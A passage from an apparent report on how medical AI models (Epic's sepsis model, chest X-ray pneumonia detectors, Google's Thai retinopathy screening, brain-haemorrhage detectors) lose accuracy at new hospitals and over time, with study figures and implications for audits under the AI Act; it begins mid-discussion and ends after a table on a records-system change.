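To fit a model, developers need to specify which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, described how Epic did this in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

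Hospitals use billing codes to get paid, and the way they assign codes varies between hospitals and between departments. A model trained on the codes also learns these habits, which may not hold at the next hospital. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised have no sepsis code, so they enter the training data as patients without sepsis, although they most need an alert. In effect, the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

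The Michigan researchers instead combined federal surveillance criteria with a definition based on diagnoses and signs of organ failure. Singh said of Epic, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, but objected that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

A later test of the model's second version shows how much the definition of sepsis alone can change the results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared one set of scores from 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts with three standard definitions. Depending on the definition, 2,366 to 5,832 encounters counted as sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94. None of the three definitions relied on billing codes alone, so the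 test doesn't show how much Epic's label hurt the first version's performance. But Epic's figure and Michigan's could both be correct, each for its own definition. Singh's definition seems better for a hospital that wants to find patients whose sepsis its staff have not yet recognised.

### The same version at different hospitals

Even with a single definition, the first version's accuracy varied widely between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network, from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in sicker patients. On a cancer ward, for example, many patients without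 sepsis also have a fast pulse and an abnormal blood count.

For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the result for each of the nine hospitals. The AUROC tended to be lower where sepsis was more common. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. Hospitals in between followed this pattern less closely, with an AUROC of 0.70 at one where the share was 8.2% and 0.60 at one where it was 6.5%. All nine results were below Epic's range.

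Similar differences exist between departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, within one hospital, 95% of the clinical variables examined had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. Differences in patient numbers may explain some of this gap, because they affect statistical significance. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent association in all nine departments.

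Patel and colleagues pooled external tests of all Epic's predictive tools, from 22 studies covering over 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. For the sepsis model, they calculated an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). That average comes from only three of the 22 studies. Two are the Michigan studies described above, which cover the same hospital over overlapping dates, and the third is the study of nine hospitals. Chance does not explain 99.7% of the variation between results, so a new hospital has little reason to expect 0.65 in particular.

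Some of Epic's other tools lost less accuracy in outside tests. Its deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Its end-of-life index fell from 0.89 to 0.76, but the result again depended partly on the patients. The index reached 0.82 among people aged 65 or over and only 0.71 to 0.73 in two groups of cancer patients. The quality of Epic's records, whatever it was, did not lead to a uniform loss of accuracy.

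### The second version

Epic responded to the meta-analysis by saying that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. In 2022, the company released a second version of the sepsis model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its training label is Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Hospitals can refit the model to data from their own past patients.

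*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had refitted the model before using it. To compare the systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold needed | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
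|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The second version clearly improved on the first, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 when run silently on the same patients. The second did better at every site, and its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a clinician's first order. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, which was about right overall, though two of the four sites were above that range and one was below it.

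The sites still differed, and Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, and these were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of the cases there, not 60%.

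The new AUROCs are not directly comparable with the 0.63 reported in 2021, because the later study includes emergency patients who went home within hours, and most of them are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. The effect is large in the data from Massachusetts, where Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained second version. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, its AUROC was 0.89 over all encounters and 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

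*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at three hospitals around Boston without local refitting. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when each patient was counted once, using their highest score. That is within the range of the four refitted models, so the improvement over the first version may not depend mainly on refitting.

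Tuttle and colleagues then tested whether the latest scores could predict sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a clinician needs to know. They repeated the test for every hour of each stay and found an average AUROC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later warnings. No property of the training data would reveal this drop, since it depends on how a hospital delivers the alerts.

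In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second, according to Epic's figures in Wong and colleagues.

### What an audit would have found

A careful audit would probably have caught the problem with the billing-code label. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to address their assumptions about what their data measure, and an auditor could ask doctors to read a sample of records and compare their diagnoses with the codes. The auditor could do this without knowing anything about future hospitals, but would need a better definition of sepsis, and the accepted definitions disagree. Under Sepsis-3, researchers usually count an infection as suspected only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated still count as free of it in both the training data and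 the tests.

The antibiotic input would have been easier to miss. Records of antibiotic orders can be complete, accurate and up to date, so that an auditor measuring errors and gaps would find none. They are still unsuitable as an input to a warning that should come before the order. To find this flaw, an auditor would have to ask, for each input, what the clinician already knows when it appears. A thorough review of data governance could include this question, but a check of the files would not.

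An auditor checking patient mix could have objected that three health systems are too few to represent hundreds of hospitals, and a knowledgeable one might have guessed that the model would do worse where patients were sicker. But the training data could not have shown that the AUROC would be 0.54 at one hospital in a network and 0.72 at another; finding that out required running the model at both.

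The second version provides some evidence that fixing the faults an audit can find helps. Epic replaced the label, and the model became more accurate on the same patients. But Epic also changed the type of model and allowed local refitting, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better data.

### A model that travelled well

Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, developed the sepsis model Sepsis Watch. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites. The researchers, some of them from Duke, concluded that the model's performance was robust and varied little.

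According to *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, Duke's developers trained their model on admissions from a single academic hospital over 14 months. An auditor who scored the two datasets on the variety of their hospitals would have rated Epic's higher. But the Duke team ended each record at the first episode of sepsis, which kept the treatment that followed out of the training data. They also trained the model on patients who arrived through the emergency department, and Summa used it in emergency departments. These decisions may have mattered more than the number of hospitals, though one successful model can't establish that.

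The high AUROC is also partly due to the setting, since emergency departments see many patients who plainly don't have sepsis. Valan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. It was between 0.177 and 0.252, so on average about four in five alerts would be false. Epic's second version scored 0.24 on the same measure in Massachusetts, using the Sepsis-3 definition. This is only a rough comparison because the measure depends on how common sepsis is, but it suggests that the two models are closer in performance than they seem when one is described as a failure and the other as a success.

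### How much accuracy models usually lose

Neither case is typical. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub et al., 2025) reviewed AI models for intensive care and found that AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 in external data. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of the studies. The AUROC of the first version of Epic's model fell by between 0.13 and 0.20 at Michigan, several times the average.

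The average drop is small because many models' scores fell only slightly, but the spread is more informative for an individual hospital. A hospital that knows only that an intensive-care model scored 0.85 in its developer's tests might expect about 0.81 on its own patients, with roughly even odds of a score below 0.80.

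## Image-reading models at new hospitals and clinics

An X-ray carries traces of the machine, settings and hospital that produced it, and a model can learn from these as well as from the patient's lungs. An X-ray therefore isn't necessarily a safer input than a hospital record, even though it has no entry for the antibiotics a doctor has already ordered.

### A pneumonia model tested at three hospital systems

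In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They knew of no earlier study that had tested whether neural networks for radiology work at outside hospitals. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital, and a patient-care network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia on 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The table gives the AUROC of three networks on images not used to train them.

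| Training images from | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's images were tested separately. AUROC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and in the combined test, knowing which hospital an image came from helps to pick the one with pneumonia. About 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without came from NIH, so in roughly 73% of pairs a model could pick the right image just by preferring Mount Sinai. In another 25%, both images came from the same hospital, and a model that knew only the hospital would have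 to guess, which is right half the time. That model would score about 0.86 without any information about the lungs, and Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861.

Researchers trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided each image in a sample from NIH into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

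This result also makes Ben-David and colleagues' error bound less useful for images. If a classifier can tell two populations apart almost perfectly, half the divergence is close to 100%, and the bound doesn't rule out any error rate at the new site. Between NIH and Mount Sinai, AUROC fell only from 0.750 to 0.695 in one direction and from 0.802 to 0.717 in the other. A drift detector that reacts to any difference in images would therefore flag nearly every new hospital, even those where the model still works tolerably.

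### How accurate data can create a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical link to the condition. A hospital's marks on an X-ray become a shortcut when both the marks and the rate of disease differ between sources.

Training adjusts a network to make its predictions closer to the labels. A metal token is easier to detect than pneumonia, and a network can reduce its error considerably by moving its predictions towards 34% for images with Mount Sinai's marks and towards 1% for images with NIH's. Training does not penalise this, because those percentages match the pneumonia rates in the training images. It also improves the network's score on the held-out test, which has images from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. At a third hospital the marks are different, so the network loses that part of its apparent skill.

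Zech and colleagues tested this account by building five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
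| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the rates moved apart, the networks did better on the hospitals that supplied the data and seemed to do worse in Indiana. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the decline is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and each AUROC there has a margin of error of about ±0.09. Still, a developer who used held-out test results to choose among the five training sets would have picked the one that led to the worst performance in Indiana.

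All five sets drew on the same images and labels, so an auditor who checked them for missing values, blurred images and wrong labels would have had no reason to prefer any of them. The sets also match in size, overall disease rate and the balance of disease between men and women. The fault appears only in a table of disease rates by hospital. That table is easy to make, and an audit under Article 10 of the AI Act could well include it, though the article doesn't explicitly require such a table.

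The table helps only if the auditor knows which sources to compare. Even a dataset from a single hospital can have the same problem as a pooled one. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through images by hand.

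The same problem appeared in models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that such models were highly accurate on images from the sources used in training but performed poorly on images from other sources. They attribute this to features such as the X-ray machine and the patient's position.

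External validation, the usual way to expose a shortcut, fails when every hospital's data contain the same shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which often appears on X-rays labelled as showing the condition. Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to detect the tube, which is much more obvious than the collapse. Such a model might do well at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who have not yet been treated. The first Epic sepsis model had a similar fault, since its score could rise because a clinician had already acted.

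### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google had a different problem in Thailand with a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's system was meant to give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

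Google had already tested the system on images from Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compares the system with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme, all of them gradable, meaning clear enough to read. Such a test can give a good estimate of how often the system reads clear images correctly, but it cannot estimate how often the system will be unable to read an image.

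For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. According to MIT Technology Review, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a certain standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, sometimes even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image, and some clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that on one morning the clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

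Refusing a poor image is better than guessing, so the design was reasonable. But the accuracy figure counts only the images the system reads, so it is higher than the share of patients who get a correct answer. If 1,000 patients attend, and the system refuses the images of 210 and reads 95% of the rest correctly, about 750 patients (75%) get a correct answer.

If anything, the training images were too good compared with the clinics' photographs, a possibility that Schwabe and colleagues raised. An auditor with a sample of those photographs could have noticed the mismatch. But inspecting the dataset would not have revealed the light in the screening room, the speed of the connection or the difficulty patients have in taking another day off work. Some of the possible remedies did not involve the data either. Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases,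 as well as adjusting the model to cope with imperfect images.

The model remained accurate in a later study of 7,651 Thai patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which found 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. A hospital could not work out from the accuracy figure alone how many patients would have to travel to a specialist.

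### Brain-haemorrhage detectors in routine use

Bleeding inside the skull is an emergency, and several companies sell software that checks CT scans for it so that radiologists can read the most urgent ones first. The software does well in published tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, gives a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% and specificity of 95.3%.

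*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) compared a year of output from one such product with radiologists' reports on the same 48,208 scans, of which 3,136 showed a bleed. The next table compares the product's performance in that study with the figures from its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which permits the sale of medical devices. The last two rows apply each pair of rates to the 48,208 scans.

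| | At FDA clearance | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93.6% | 81.5% |
| Specificity | 92.3% | 97.4% |
| Missed bleeds | about 200 | about 580 |
| False alarms | about 3,470 | about 1,170 |

The product made about half as many errors in total as expected from its clearance figures, but it missed nearly three times as many bleeds. Chavoshi and colleagues describe this performance as worse than at clearance, which is reasonable because the product is meant to find bleeds. A higher alert threshold would produce fewer alarms and more misses, and so could a different mix of patients.

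There is good evidence that the mix of patients affects the detector's measured sensitivity. The detector found 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 mm and 75.2% of smaller ones. It found 86.8% of acute bleeds, but only 69.2% of those that were days or weeks old and 66.8% of chronic ones. If we treat every bleed as either large or small, the overall sensitivity of 81.5% implies that about 30% were large. In a test where 89% were large, the same detector would have had a sensitivity of 93.6%, the same as its figure at clearance. The spectrum effect could therefore produce the gap without any change in the model, though this doesn't prove that the clearance test had such a mix.

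Part of the gap may also come from the labels. There were too many scans to reread, so Chavoshi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general language model, to extract the diagnoses from the radiologists' reports. On 100 reports that senior radiologists had labelled, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 96% and its specificity 97%. Because bleeds are rare, even a small error rate among the scans without bleeds would add many false bleed labels. If 300 of the 3,136 labelled bleeds were such mistakes, and the detector correctly flagged none of them, the detector's true sensitivity would be about 90%.

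Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) have since published a larger version of the study. According to Willemink's *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*, it covers 101,944 scans from 17 hospitals in one health system, and sensitivity among outpatients was 72.2%. Willemink suspects that the vendor trained the product mostly on acute cases from emergency departments, but cannot check because the vendor has not disclosed its training data. A data-quality certificate could help somewhat here, because an auditor with access to the data could at least say whether it included outpatients, which would matter to a hospital with a large outpatient clinic.

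Whether the missed bleeds harm anyone depends on the radiologist, who reads every scan anyway. Savage and colleagues (2024) tested a detector from the same vendor on 9,954 scans. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* reports that radiologists were right on 99.5% of scans without the detector and 99.2% with it, and took an average of 147 minutes to report without it and 150 minutes with it. Both accuracy figures are probably too high, because the researchers rechecked only the 447 scans on which the software and the radiologist disagreed, so a bleed that both missed counted as no bleed. Still, the results give a hospital little reason to expect that such a detector will make diagnosis faster or more accurate.

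Results from Seoul look better. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four products on the same 436 emergency scans and found AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 for the three that give a probability. Sensitivity across all four ranged from 85% to 92%. The products missed between 17% and 35% of small bleeds and none of the large ones, a pattern similar to that in the American study. The sample contained only 52 bleeds, so each missed bleed changes a product's sensitivity by about two percentage points.

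Kim and colleagues began with 615 scans and excluded 179, or 29%. The excluded scans included 71 with metal artefacts and 21 on which the patient had moved too much. The exclusions made the comparison between products fairer, but a hospital can't exclude such patients. The published figures apply only to the images that researchers kept, as with the gradable photographs in Thailand.

### Approved tools away from where they were developed

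We can learn little about approved tools in general from individual products. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) covers 171 studies of tools that had regulatory approval or were in clinical use, with 209,772 patients in total. About four-fifths of the models worked from scans, endoscopy or other diagnostic tests. The studies compared the tools with human practitioners on the same cases. Accuracy here means the share of cases each got right.

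| Where the study took place | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% |

At new sites, the tools were nearly 9 percentage points less accurate, while the practitioners were only 1 point less accurate, so harder cases are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the two rows come from different studies of different tools, and this kind of accuracy depends on how common each disease was.

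Chen and colleagues found that the tools lose their advantage in unfamiliar populations but remain about as good as clinicians, which they call a "performance parity paradox". They argue that such a tool could still help where specialists are scarce, which is plausible, but the evidence for parity is thin. In lower-middle-income countries, the AI was right in 76.7% of cases and practitioners in 82.2%. The difference isn't statistically significant, but few studies came from these countries, so a real deficit could easily go undetected. No studies came from low-income countries.

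All of these tools had been approved or put into routine use. Whatever regulators had checked did not ensure that the tools would still outperform clinicians at new sites.

### The size of the loss

A more direct measure compares how the same model performs in its developers' own tests and at outside sites. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six studies of CT and MRI models since 2022 that met their criteria. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.03, close to the average for intensive-care models. Specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points, and sensitivity stayed above 85% in most outside tests.

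The 24-point drop in specificity comes from one model for detecting neck fractures, which fell from 94% to 70% among older trauma patients. That study had 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without, so chance alone could move the 70% by more than ten points either way. Of the other three models with specificity figures, two improved at the outside site and one lost a single point. The review lists four sensitivity results from outside sites (95%, 86%, 83% and 74%), and only two are above 85%.

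An earlier review that Suleman and colleagues cite is probably a better guide, because it covered 86 algorithms. On outside data, 81% of them performed worse, and nearly a quarter had an AUROC drop of 0.10 or more. A hospital is therefore likely to see only a small loss in performance, but the chance of a serious one is too large to ignore.

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) studied a model whose performance fell more than most at new sites. The model classifies the edge of a breast mass on a mammogram as smooth, blurred or spiky, and uses that to estimate whether the mass is cancer. Its developers, at Duke University, trained it to ignore the surrounding tissue. When the researchers tested it on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a software vendor, the parts of the image that most influenced its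 output still lay almost entirely within the area of the mass. This largely rules out the explanation that the model was relying on something outside the mass, such as a token in the corner of the image.

The model was still less accurate on images from outside Duke. Its AUROC for classifying the edge was 0.95 at Duke, 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 on iCAD's images. The AUROC for cancer fell by an average of 0.12 across this model and two others that the researchers had trained on the same Duke images. The samples were small (58 women at Emory, 207 from iCAD, and 78 images in the Duke test), and the confidence intervals for cancer overlap, so the true loss could be much smaller. But three models of different design all did worse, which suggests that the sets of images differ. One possible difference is in the labels, because a single radiologist classified the edges in the training images, and radiologists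 elsewhere may distinguish blurred edges from spiky ones differently.

### Training on more hospitals

Training on data from more hospitals might partly solve this problem. In the pneumonia study, the network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data had the highest AUROC in Indiana, 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks trained on one source alone. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the margins of error overlap, but pooling at least did no visible harm there. It raised the result on held-out data from the training hospitals much more, to 0.931. Developers who pool data may well get a better model but a more misleading estimate of how good it is.

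Suleman and colleagues also conclude that training at several centres helped. One of their two examples is convincing, because the accuracy of a model that classifies tumours in bone fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% at outside hospitals. In the other, a prostate cancer model's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, which ties for the largest loss among the four models with comparable figures. They cite a chest X-ray study with 610,000 images from five institutions, in which models trained jointly across institutions did better on outside data than models trained at one site.

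Among the haemorrhage detectors, *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* provides the best evidence for using broad data. The developers collected 55,179 scans from five centres, then ran the model at a sixth for over six months. Accuracy was 99.4% in their own validation and 96.0% on 452 scans at the new centre. The error rate therefore rose from 0.6% to 4.0%. Even if most hospitals would be happy with 96% accuracy, one that planned its staffing around the developers' figure would have seen nearly seven times as many mistakes as it expected.

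Developers can also improve outside performance without any new patients. In one study that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, a model for finding multiple sclerosis lesions improved from an AUROC of 0.836 to 0.933 on outside data after its developers added computer-generated lesions to the training images. In *Evaluation of techniques to improve a deep learning algorithm*, researchers trained haemorrhage models on scans from Canada, the United States and Brazil and tested them in India. Changing the image preparation and network design raised an average precision score from 0.77 to 0.93. Both versions were trained on scans from the same patients, so they would have scored the same in an audit of the patient collection's breadth.

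Training on images from more hospitals helps most when the added hospitals resemble the one that will use the model. It helps less, and can mislead, when the added hospitals differ in both their disease rates and the marks they leave on images. The number of hospitals in the training data doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Corrections for fairness at a second site

A provider can show an auditor that a bias correction worked on the provider's own test data. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such corrections still work on data from elsewhere.

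The researchers trained 3,456 models on one collection of chest X-rays from Boston, varying the finding to detect, the patient characteristic (age, race, sex, or race and sex together), the training method and its settings. Some methods aim to remove differences between groups, for instance by giving more weight to groups with less data or by penalising a network for retaining information about race. They measured fairness as the gap between two groups in the rate of the most harmful error, usually a missed disease.

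Without correction, the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. Several of the methods closed this gap on the Boston test images with little loss of AUROC. A provider with that result would have a good case that it complied with Article 10.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. It was a reasonable guide for eight of the 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic. For three others the relation was positive but weak, and for the remaining five the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

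Their earlier preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a model trained on Stanford images to identify X-rays that showed no disease. At Stanford, it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate. At a Boston hospital, that rate rose by about 4 percentage points for women and 1 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The developers could not have measured this gap at Stanford, however carefully they balanced the data.

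More recent models have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a large general-purpose model on five public collections of chest X-rays and found bigger gaps between patient groups in the model's diagnoses than in radiologists' diagnoses. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients.

A network trained only to find disease often has internal features that can also be used to predict a patient's age, sex or race. Yang and colleagues found that, among the models they trained, those whose features contained the least information about such characteristics were often the fairest at other hospitals. A developer can use this finding before seeing any outside data. All 3,456 models were trained on the same Boston images, so choosing among them requires examining the models themselves.

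## Models that lose accuracy over time where they are used

A hospital can avoid many of these problems by having a model built on its own patients' records, but the model will score patients who arrive after those records were made. Treatments improve, laboratories replace their equipment, and patients arrive older or with different illnesses. Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an expiry date, which is usually implicit.

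### Kidney-injury models over nine years

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which some patients develop while in hospital for another reason. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predict it. Some were regressions, like the first version of Epic's sepsis model, and others used machine learning methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks. The researchers then tested the models on admissions from each of the next nine years.

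All the models still ranked patients about as well as before, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but their calibration worsened because they overestimated risk. The main reason seems to be that kidney injury became less common. According to Van Calster and colleagues, it fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would overestimate by about a quarter. The actual error may have been larger, because patients also became older and more of them had diabetes, which a model would normally treat as signs of higher risk.

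The overestimate grew over time in the regressions but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis (2017) repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission in a thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, and found that one kind of penalised regression drifted about as little as the random forest. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes the opposite result in a study of hospital readmissions, where logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients while the tree-based models gave estimates that were somewhat too extreme. A hospital therefore can't avoid drift just by choosing the right type of model.

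EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, came to overestimate risk much more over time. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so its estimate had risen from 1.4 to 2.7 times the true rate. Surgeons may have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients as anaesthesia and aftercare improved, which would explain why predicted risk rose while the death rate fell. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. In the last year, an average hospital would have looked excellent if it had compared its deaths with the model's predictions.

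### Overestimated risk at a treatment threshold

Suppose doctors use a model on 1,000 patients and treat anyone whose estimated risk is at least 10%. The estimates were accurate when the hospital bought the model, but the disease has since become half as common in every group of patients.

| Number of patients | True risk | Model's estimate | Patients who will fall ill if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
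| 100 | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| 200 | 8% | 16% | 16 |
| 300 | 4% | 8% | 12 |
| 400 | 1% | 2% | 4 |

With correct estimates, the doctors would treat only the 100 patients in the top row, 20 of whom would otherwise fall ill. With the doubled estimates, they would treat 300, 36 of whom would otherwise fall ill. Both sets of estimates rank the patients in the same order, so the AUROC is the same, and a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would not notice the error.

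With doubled estimates, doctors treat 200 more patients per 1,000, of whom 16 need treatment and 184 do not. That is 11.5 unnecessary treatments for each needed one, but doctors who set a threshold of 10% in effect accept at most nine. At this threshold, net benefit, a common measure of a model's clinical usefulness, equals the number of needed treatments minus one ninth of the number of unnecessary ones. Per 1,000 patients, it is 11.1 with correct estimates (20 − 80/9) and 6.7 with doubled ones (36 − 264/9). Doubling the estimates therefore reduces net benefit by 40%, even though the model ranks patients the same way.

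The hospital could repair this model without retraining it by halving every estimate. It would need enough known outcomes to discover the error. It might also need permission, because licences for commercial models may forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain them, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022).

### A new records system in Boston

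Software changes can reduce a model's accuracy much faster. Many researchers have built models from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To protect privacy, the public version shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, so developers can't train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got permission to see the real years for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012 to predict whether the patient would die during the stay.

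When the hospital replaced its records system in 2008, the item number for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. Nurses still measured heart rate correctly, but a model that had learned how item 211 relates to death no longer received values for it and had not been trained on item 220045.

The table gives the largest fall in AUROC between 2003, the first test year, and any later year. The researchers retrained the models every year on all earlier records, so these figures already include the benefit of regular updates.

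| Type of model | Each item code kept separate | Items grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.22 | 0.13 |
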